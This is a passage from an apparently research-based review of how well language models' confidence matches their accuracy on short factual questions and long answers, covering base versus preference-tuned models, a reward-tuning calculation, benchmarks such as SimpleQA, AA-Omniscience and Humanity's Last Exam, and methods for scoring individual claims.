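Nakkiran and colleagues ran by far the broadest comparison. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets contain factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two contain mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level). They used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and sampled 50 answers to each question. They then grouped the answers by meaning, took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE.

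Every prompt contained five worked examples, which makes the comparison fairer to the base models. The examples also showed the models whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of reasoning that ended in an answer.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Their good calibration on exams is therefore not just a product of the listed options, at least for short answers from models that have seen a few examples of the format. Calibration on these short answers didn't depend much on size, and even models with less than a billion parameters did well, whereas several earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice tests improved as base models grew.

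Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct, for example, the base version of Qwen3 8B had errors of 0.017 and 0.031 in the two short styles, while the tuned version had errors of about 0.95 and 0.51. An error of 0.95 is possible only if the model gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost never right. Nakkiran and colleagues report that some models, especially Qwen models, started to reason even when told to reply in a single word, and that they excluded replies that were too long. If a tuned model kept opening with the same unusable phrase and some of those replies were not excluded, the procedure would count them as unanimous wrong answers. The direction of the result holds across many models, but the most extreme errors may be partly due to the format.

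Reasoning before answering worsened calibration even in base models, making them underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it had only a weak plurality because many chains of reasoning went wrong. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a tuned version that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of tuning and reasoning.

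### Separating the training stages

Most of these pairs, like the two Llamas, consist of a base model and a finished assistant. For one line of models, Nakkiran and colleagues could measure calibration after each training stage, because the developers had released every checkpoint. These were Mistral 7B, a version trained only with SFT, and a version trained further with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and both earlier models were better calibrated.

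The comparison between the SFT and DPO models is the most direct evidence that the calibration loss from preference tuning extends to short free answers. The two are the same model before and after DPO, and the researchers measured confidence in the meaning of the answer, so a change of wording alone can't explain the difference. However, this is a single pair, built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and DPO is only one method of preference tuning.

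Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, also examined the tuning stages separately but got a different result. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on instructions, then applied RLHF with a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of responses from three language models. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration. RLHF produced no significant further rise in ECE, and ECE did not worsen over three passes through the RLHF data.

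Besides MMLU, Zhu and colleagues used two tests without answer options. In one, the model continued a passage of ordinary text, and they checked whether its next token matched the original. In the other, the model continued a Wikipedia text from where the name of a person, place or other entity began. They scored only the first token of the name, reasoning that a model that got it right could probably complete the rest. Calibration changed in much the same way on all three tests during instruction tuning and RLHF.

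These tests go beyond multiple choice, but they are still far from open questions because the text before the gap fixes most of the answer's phrasing. The probability of the first token also can't distinguish between two names that begin with the same token.

A bigger problem is that they used LoRA for RLHF to save computation. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, calibration error grew only slightly with more LoRA training, often by around 0.001, whereas full fine-tuning made it visibly worse. RLHF may therefore have looked harmless because LoRA kept the model from changing much. The result does show that a round of RLHF need not worsen calibration, but it is weak evidence about the heavier training that companies give their assistants.

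The two studies also seem to disagree about SFT, which did little harm to calibration in the Mistral line but was the main cause of harm in LLaMA 7B. Differences in the training data may explain this. The greatest harm came from full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that a GPT model generated from only 175 seed tasks. A more varied set written by volunteers did less harm, and in nearly all the experiments calibration got worse as training went on. Apparently, SFT can overfit a small, repetitive dataset.

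### Why pretraining should calibrate whole answers

It isn't obvious why base models do so well here, since pretraining scores only their next-token probabilities, not the meaning of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step mechanism.

Take again the model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, with the 70% now summed over all wordings of its top answer. Its average loss on the choice of answer is then

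−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability of its top answer to 60%, the loss would be 0.673. It can do this by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. The relative frequency of the wordings stays the same, so nothing else in the loss changes. A model that doesn't make this adjustment misses a small but certain reduction in loss.

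Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping strings into answers, the model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The adjustment may depend on how confident the model is, but it must treat all wordings of the top answer alike. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly. The possible reduction in loss shrinks quickly as the calibration error gets smaller. In the example, it would be 0.023 for a model at 70% but only 0.005 for one at 65%.

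The next step assumes that a pretrained model has already made every adjustment it could easily learn, because training would have found it. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker statement of this kind for neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the assumption plausible because it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall. They also argue that it fits language model training, which developers stop before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers often train image classifiers past that point, and some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.

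That leaves the question of which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start lowering the probability of a "Paris" answer before it has written "Paris". To do so it needs to know, at every point, how likely it is to end up with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that with this knowledge the adjustment is simple. Each possible next token has its probability multiplied by

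1 + (c − 1) × g

and the results are then rescaled. Here c is the factor for the whole answer (0.64 in the example) and g is the probability that the answer will be the top one if the model writes that token next. The token "Paris" gets a factor of 0.64, because it settles the matter. "Lyon" gets a factor of 1. "It's" leaves things open, so if g is still 0.7 its factor is 0.75.

The proof shows that a small addition to the model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it, so this step too is partly conjecture. The full argument predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one.

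This prediction can be tested without the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to output the final answer distribution immediately, for each of the three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the adapter could predict the distribution well, the base model was also well calibrated. The failures were mainly with chain-of-thought answers, where a model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the reasoning. The smallest model also failed when it had to answer in full sentences. These fifteen data points support the idea reasonably well but don't prove it, since they come from one model family and one dataset.

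Preference tuning doesn't minimize a next-token loss on real answers, so the equivalence between calibration and a minimal loss no longer applies, and training need not correct the 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning, but doesn't rule it out. Predicting overconfidence also requires considering what the reward favours.

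### What a reward can do to confidence

RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The solution to this problem is well known:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

DPO starts from the same formula. As in the pretraining argument, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each string by a factor and rescales, but here the size of the factor depends on the reward rather than on how often the answer turns out to be correct.

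As an illustration with invented numbers, take questions on which a model gives its top answer 60% and is right 60% of the time, so that it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the top answer earns 1 point more reward than the alternatives and β is 1. The odds of the top answer, 60 to 40, are multiplied by e, or about 2.72. Its probability rises to

0.6 × 2.72 / (0.6 × 2.72 + 0.4) = 0.80

The top answer does not change, so accuracy remains at 60%. The model goes from perfect calibration to a gap of 20 points without forgetting or learning any facts. The table shows how the effect depends on starting confidence and β, again for a model that was calibrated before tuning.

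| Confidence before, and accuracy | Confidence after, β = 1 | Confidence after, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Weaker penalties do more damage, and confidence has little room to change on questions where it was already high. The reward advantage of 1 is arbitrary. If the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model couldn't distinguish between the questions, the top answer at 60% would have an average advantage of 0.2. Confidence would then rise to 65% with β at 1 and to 92% with β at 0.1.

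A reward for style can leave semantic confidence unchanged. For example, a model might give Paris 60% and Lyon 40%, and write each answer half the time as a single word and half the time as a full sentence. If a full sentence earns 1 extra point whichever city it names, the reward favors both cities equally and Paris stays at 60%, but the probability of the full sentence about Paris rises from 30% to 44%.

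Paris stays at 60% only because full sentences are equally common for both answers. Suppose instead that the model uses a full sentence for three-quarters of its Paris answers but only a quarter of its Lyon answers, perhaps because it writes more fluently about what it knows better. The same reward for full sentences then raises Paris from 60% to 71%. A preference for assured, complete prose could make a model overconfident about facts even if raters never considered whether an answer was true.

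Unlike this calculation, real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and the model has to apply what it learned from one set of questions to others. The reward could also favour a less common answer, in which case confidence would fall. The formula shows that preference tuning can easily cause overconfidence, but it doesn't predict how overconfident a given assistant will be.

### Why the studies disagree

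The four comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Models compared | Confidence signal | Result after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, base and chat | Ten samples grouped by meaning, or log probabilities | ECE up by 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Wang and Holmes | Llama 3.1 70B, base and instruct | Average agreement with ten samples | Much smaller rise, except on TruthfulQA |
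| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, instruction-tuned and RLHF | Probability of a single token | No significant rise from RLHF |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | Share of 50 samples with the same meaning | DPO model clearly worse |

Wang and Holmes attribute their milder result to the confidence signal they used. They say Tian and colleagues measured confidence in the tokens, which tuning can change through wording alone, whereas their own study measured confidence in the answer. The reward example shows that the two can differ. But Tian and colleagues say they estimated model probabilities from ten samples, using a language model to group answers with the same meaning. Log probabilities appear instead in several of their captions, including the caption for the plot comparing the base and chat models. If that plot is also based on samples, both studies measured confidence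 in meaning, and the signal explains much less of the gap between their results than Wang and Holmes suggest.

The small number of samples doesn't explain it either. Using few samples tends to overstate an unsure model's confidence, so it should affect a base model more than a tuned one that mostly gives the same answer. That would make the base model look overconfident and hide part of the calibration loss from tuning, yet Tian and colleagues found the larger loss.

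Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3.1 Instruct were post-trained differently, and the strength of the reward and the penalty can greatly change the outcome. Llama 3.1 is also the stronger model. If it was already confident in most of its TriviaQA and SciQ answers, and usually right, tuning had little room to make it overconfident there, as in the bottom row of the reward table. This would also fit the larger loss on TruthfulQA, where models are less confident. Neither study tested this directly, for instance by comparing questions on which the two base models were equally confident.

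TruthfulQA is a poor guide to ordinary questions. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory doesn't predict calibration on it even for base models, because its questions target mistakes common in the training text. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it confidently even before preference tuning, so the high ECEs of all five assistants on this dataset may partly predate tuning.

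The result from Zhu and colleagues is the easiest to reconcile with the others because their RLHF was light, it started from a model whose calibration had already worsened, and they scored single tokens in running text. The Mistral comparison avoids all three problems, so it is stronger evidence on whether preference tuning can harm the calibration of short answers. But it covers only one DPO model, which makes it weak evidence of how large the harm typically is.

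## Short factual questions put to successive chat models

Most of the comparisons so far relied on models whose base version is public. The companies behind the assistants that most people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give access only to the finished product, often without token probabilities. Testers therefore put the same short factual questions to each new release. Some only grade the answers, while others also measure stated confidence or the agreement among repeated answers.

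These tests now cover releases from GPT-4o in 2024 to Gemini 4 in autumn 2026. Most of the results are accuracies or error rates, and the few that measure calibration use different questions, prompts and formulas, so together they are not a reliable record of how calibration has changed over the years.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI published the SimpleQA test in October 2024, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, each with a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. One example is who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The trainers checked four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it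 if the two trainers disagreed. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. SimpleQA's questions were chosen this way using GPT-4, so the benchmark is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 and closely related models. But the Claude models of the time also scored low, so the questions are probably hard for models in general.

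A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, but a hedged wrong answer still counts as incorrect.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
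| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

(For GPT-4o, the paper prints 38.0% in the last column. This must be a slip, because the value can't be lower than the share of all questions.)

The o1 models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they declined to answer more often than the GPT-4o models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests this may be because the reasoning helps them recognize when they don't know something. If so, it didn't help o1-mini much, since 89% of the answers it gave were wrong.

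Wei and colleagues also ran two tests of calibration, which these percentages don't measure. In the first, they asked the OpenAI models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was well below the confidence they stated. In each pair, the larger model was better calibrated.

The second test compared how often a model gave its most common answer, over 100 attempts at each question, with how often that answer was correct. o1-preview did best, with the two rates roughly equal. So a fully trained assistant can be close to calibrated on hard questions when judged by answer frequency, while overstating its confidence by another measure.

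There are two reasons to be careful with the result for o1-preview. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by exact string rather than by meaning, which lowers the frequency of the top answer and can hide overconfidence. o1-preview also produces new reasoning on every attempt, which may make its answers vary more than those of a model that answers immediately. The paper shows only curves and gives no ECE, so the result can't be compared numerically with those of later models.

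### Abstention changes which answers count

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure removes its weakest answers from the test. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, show how much this can matter. They cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals were about Colombian municipalities), fixing or dropping faulty items and favouring questions that leading models got wrong. They tested 13 models, five of which are in this table:

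| Model | Correct | Attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 96.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally reliable when they answered, but GPT-5 answered far more often. GPT-5 mini got fewer questions right overall than o4-mini, released a few months earlier, but its answers were much more reliable. Whether OpenAI's small models had improved therefore depends on which of these two measures is used, and neither measures confidence.

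An invented example shows how abstention affects a calibration score. A model is asked 100 questions. It is 90% sure of its answer on 40 and would get 34 right, 70% sure on 30 and would get 15 right, and 50% sure on the other 30 and would get 6 right. The tester scores only the questions the model answers.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | ECE |
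| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 40 surest | 34 | 6 | 34% | 85% | 0.05 |
| The 70 surest | 49 | 21 | 49% | 70% | 0.11 |
| All 100, with forced guesses | 55 | 45 | 55% | 55% | 0.17 |

The model's knowledge and confidence are the same in each row, but its ECE more than triples between the first and the last. Forcing the model to guess can also lower the ECE. If it got 15 of its 30 least certain answers right, it would be calibrated on those, and the ECE would fall from 0.11 to 0.08.

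Chat models decline questions at different rates, which makes it hard to compare accuracy across a series of releases. *SimpleQA Verified*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI publishes its own runs of the test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models, with every question, that this is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models Epoch ran again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch then retired the scores it had measured without the instruction. It publishes only the share of correct answers, so the change makes accuracy easier to compare but doesn't produce a calibration score.

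Abstention can also distort comparisons of a model before and after preference tuning. If tuning teaches the model to decline the questions it is least sure about, and the researcher scores only attempted answers, the tuned model is effectively scored on easier questions than the base model. This may hide part of the calibration loss. Forcing both models to guess means they are scored on the same questions, but it includes answers that the tuned model would often not give to a real user.

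### Hallucination rates

The most up-to-date series of this kind is AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, the opposite of Epoch's instruction. They calculate two scores besides accuracy:

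index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. In November 2025 GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions, incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right, but its index of 4.8, the highest of the 36 models, implies that it was wrong on only about 31%. A model that declined every question would have come fourth with an index of 0, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

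The hallucination rate mainly measures how readily a model answers when it doesn't know, so it isn't a calibration error either. If a model answers 100 questions with 98% confidence and gets 98 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it didn't decline the two questions it got wrong. In the invented example above, the rate would be 9%, 41% and 100% in the three rows.

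That readiness differs a lot between current products. According to karozieminski's newsletter post *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a rate of 86% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 36%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a rate of 11%. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so its results can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's index of 44, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the older questions.

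System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, can have the same limitation. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. The model got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9% and got the remaining 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. The main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model scores higher by declining a question than by answering it wrongly. The score doesn't compare the model's confidence, stated or measured, with its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also noted a lack of calibration results in recent public reports.

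### o3 and Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions whose testers do ask for a confidence. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, analysed four OpenAI models for the company Scale:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
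| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

The error here is a root mean square, which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. It should never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but it is about two points smaller for the first three models, so small differences in the table mean little.

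The last column suggests that the drop in calibration error from 83% for o1 to 34% for o3 is not a breakthrough in calibration, although it is much too large to be due to rounding. When Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, o3's error stayed almost the same. o3 spread its stated confidence almost evenly over the whole scale, and within the bins there was no clear relation between confidence and accuracy. On a test where models are usually wrong, any model can reduce its calibration error by stating lower numbers, whether or not those numbers distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

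On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, o3 got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of 84%. Its calibration error was 24%, compared with 4% for o1. When Han and colleagues also asked for an explanation of the confidence score, the error fell to 9%, although o3 never gave the explanation. Its lower confidence on HLE was therefore at least partly due to a general tendency to state lower confidence. But all four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K, so their stated confidence did reflect difficulty to some extent.

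HLE also tests more than recall. It mixes multiple-choice questions with short written answers, and many questions need a long chain of reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, half of the questions in HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000, test reasoning and half test knowledge. The set includes 272 questions with an image. A model's calibration error on HLE therefore doesn't show how well calibrated it is on factual questions answered in free text.

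### The same questions with answer options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) directly measured how much the question format matters. Nine assistants answered factual questions in their own words and stated their confidence. They were then given the same questions with four options, the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. The table shows four of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

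| Model and dataset | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, options | ECE, free | ECE, options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 70B, SimpleQA | 12.7% | 55.8% | 0.760 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

GPT-4o would look very well calibrated on SimpleQA if it were tested only with options. The options raised its accuracy but seem to have barely changed its confidence. If GPT-4o was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.80 in free answers and 0.77 with options. The same calculation gives 0.83 and 0.79 for GPT-4o mini. These estimates are rough, partly because models declined more often without options (Gemma 2 9B didn't attempt a third of the free SimpleQA questions), and the ECE depends on how those cases are counted.

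Options reduced the ECE in 25 of the 27 combinations. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on TriviaQA, the easiest dataset. Chhikara suspects that the options made these models too confident. That can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. With options, it got only about 4.5% of the questions wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At least 0.038 of its ECE of 0.083 must therefore come from underconfidence. The wording of the prompt may have contributed. In the free-answer version, a worked example gives "Paris" as the capital of France with only 91% confidence. If the models followed this example for easy facts, they would be underconfident on a dataset where they are right 95% of the time.

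### More reasoning on the same question

Many recent models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate before answering. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning about Uncertainty*, 2026) varied it for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for the model's confidence each time. On SimpleQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy slightly and ECE by much more. On GPQA, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%.

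The results probably differ because reasoning can solve a physics problem but can't supply an obscure date that the model never learned. It can still produce arguments for a wrong date. Mei and colleagues found that ECE also rose on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Since accuracy on those questions is zero, their ECE equals the average confidence, so the models had become more confident in wrong answers. Mei and colleagues report a rise in ECE of 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

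A model's weights are the same at every effort level, so its calibration on short factual questions can get worse without further training. A tester who compares an old model run without reasoning to its successor run at high effort may mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of training.

### Comparing releases without their base models

Only four of the studies in this section measure calibration, and they don't form a continuous series:

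| Study | Models | Confidence signal | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o and o1 models | Stated confidence; frequency over 100 repeats | Curves only |
| Han and colleagues | o1, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini | Stated confidence | Root-mean-square error |
| Chhikara | Nine assistants, including GPT-4o | Stated confidence | ECE |
| Mei and colleagues | Four reasoning models, including o3-mini | Stated confidence | ECE |

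The studies show that assistants from several companies were badly overconfident when they had to give a numerical confidence for their answers to hard factual questions. They also show that the degree of overconfidence can differ greatly between products.

Comparisons of successive chat models can't show that preference tuning caused the overconfidence. A new release may differ from the previous one in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, preference data and reasoning training. Suppose one release has an ECE of 0.30 and its successor has 0.20 on the same test. If their base models had 0.25 and 0.02, post-training added 0.05 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. The newer release would be better calibrated even though its post-training added more than three times as much error. Even with both base models, isolating the effect of preference tuning would require checkpoints from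 immediately before and after it.

Comparing different companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Chhikara contrasts Qwen's QwQ 32B, which the paper classes as trained without RLHF, with two Llama models that had RLHF, and concludes that RLHF alone doesn't guarantee better calibration. But the Llama models have only 8 billion parameters and were trained on different data. The paper also suggests that RLHF helped larger GPT-4 models assess themselves better, but all the GPT-4 models in the study had RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated they would have been without it.

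## How to score confidence claim by claim in a long answer

In a long answer such as a biography, each atomic claim needs its own confidence score and verdict. The usual procedure has seven steps: choose prompts, generate answers, split them into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, check it against a source, attach a confidence score, and calculate the calibration scores. An error at any step can look like a change in calibration.

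Researchers developed the first five steps to measure factual accuracy, not confidence. Two systems established this method: FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia, and SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks answers on many topics with Google searches.

### Choosing prompts and generating answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three assistants for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific facts rather than opinions, and because Wikipedia covers people fairly well and seldom contradicts itself. A model's score is the share of its claims that the source supports, averaged over all the answers it didn't decline to give:

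FActScore = average over answers of (supported claims / all claims)

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%.

The mix of famous and obscure people in a study can greatly change the calibration error it measures. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. If a model with those scores assigned 85% confidence to every claim, it would be overconfident by 5 points in the first group and 69 points in the second.

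Results for biographies may not carry over to other writing. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, counted about two checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies but only 0.03 in its stories. They also found that a model's factual score on one kind of task didn't necessarily predict its score on another.

Answer length also affects the score. In all three assistants that Min and colleagues tested, claims near the end of a biography were significantly less reliable than claims near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that models mention widely known facts first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. If preference tuning makes a model write more, its average accuracy can therefore fall without any loss of knowledge. In a later test on biographies of 500 other people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally accurate, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made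 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

### Splitting the text into claims

Sentences are too coarse to score as single claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. For FActScore, Min and colleagues had InstructGPT draft a list of short statements, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators then corrected the list. SAFE reuses the FActScore prompt almost unchanged.

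It isn't obvious how finely to split an answer into claims. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) note in *Molecular Facts* that "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" could be one claim or three, covering the medal, the event and the year. They cite a comparison in which different methods produced averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) adds that the same text can get a different FActScore from a different splitter, and that a splitter may add claims the text didn't make or omit some that it did. Both checkpoints in a comparison therefore need the same splitter, and the analysis is worth repeating with a second splitter.

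Many of the resulting claims aren't worth checking. Song and colleagues' human raters found trivial claims ("3.2 is a number") and vague ones ("All My Sons has key themes") in SAFE's output. SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

Repetition distorts measured calibration because one fact counts several times. Suppose a model writes five claims at 80% confidence and four are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the splitter produces three versions of the false claim, only four out of seven are true, and the ECE is 0.23. Trivial claims usually lower the ECE. If a model writes ten claims at 90% confidence and six are true, its ECE is 0.30. Ten more claims such as "she is a person", all true and all at 100%, would halve it to 0.15.

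Song and colleagues' system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a specific event or state that an outside source could confirm. Raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. But to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's final step, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking, so the margin may overstate VeriScore's advantage.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Core* that a model can get a factual score above 80% by restating obvious facts. To address this, their method filters the claims after the answer is split, keeping only a set in which no claim entails another. When it has to choose between claims, it favours the most informative, meaning the one least likely to be true given only facts true of nearly anyone, such as that the subject is a person.

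### Making each claim understandable alone

A claim such as "His notable film credits include *The Game*" can't be checked until "His" is replaced with a name. FActScore's splitter often leaves such pronouns in place. SAFE has a language model rewrite the claim using the rest of the answer, then judge whether it is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues found that this relevance check also removes some checkable claims.

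Even a full name may not be enough to identify the person in a claim. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a medal in athletics. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" could pass the check if a source about another Ann Jansson supports it. The rewritten claim has to identify her as the Swedish footballer.

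Each detail added to a claim can be wrong or missing from the source. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might become "The compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018". If the source gives the year but doesn't say that the album is a compilation, the expanded claim fails even though the year is correct.

To measure this, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported everything in an answer except one such detail. Rewriting with SAFE's prompt changed 3.9% of all claims from supported to unsupported, and rewriting with a looser prompt changed 13.4%. After inspecting these cases by hand, they judged that 44% of the first group and 73% of the second contained too much information, or about 2% and 10% of all claims. Their own method first uses a language model to check whether the name is ambiguous, then adds only the detail that resolves the ambiguity.

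### Checking claims against a source

FActScore's automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether the claim is true. SAFE runs Google searches and, according to *HalluLens* (2025), used GPT-3.5 as its judge. The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the search finds nothing decisive.

Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from language models against search results. The evidence supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and was inconclusive for the other 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review". Others included a detail that no search result mentioned. VeriScore counts all inconclusive claims as unsupported.

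That decision can reverse a finding about calibration. Suppose a model's average confidence in those 320 claims was 90%. If inconclusive claims count as false, its accuracy is 55% and it is badly overconfident. If the study leaves them out, 176 of the remaining 185 claims (95%) are true and the model is slightly underconfident. The true accuracy is presumably between the two, so a study should report both.

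Whether a claim counts as "unsupported" also depends on the source. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found seven that no particular sentence in Wikipedia contradicted. In most of those seven, Wikipedia didn't mention something that it probably would have if it were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Annotators had mislabeled three other claims, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and compared how many claims each version marked as supported or unsupported. The correlation was 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones, which reveal overconfidence.

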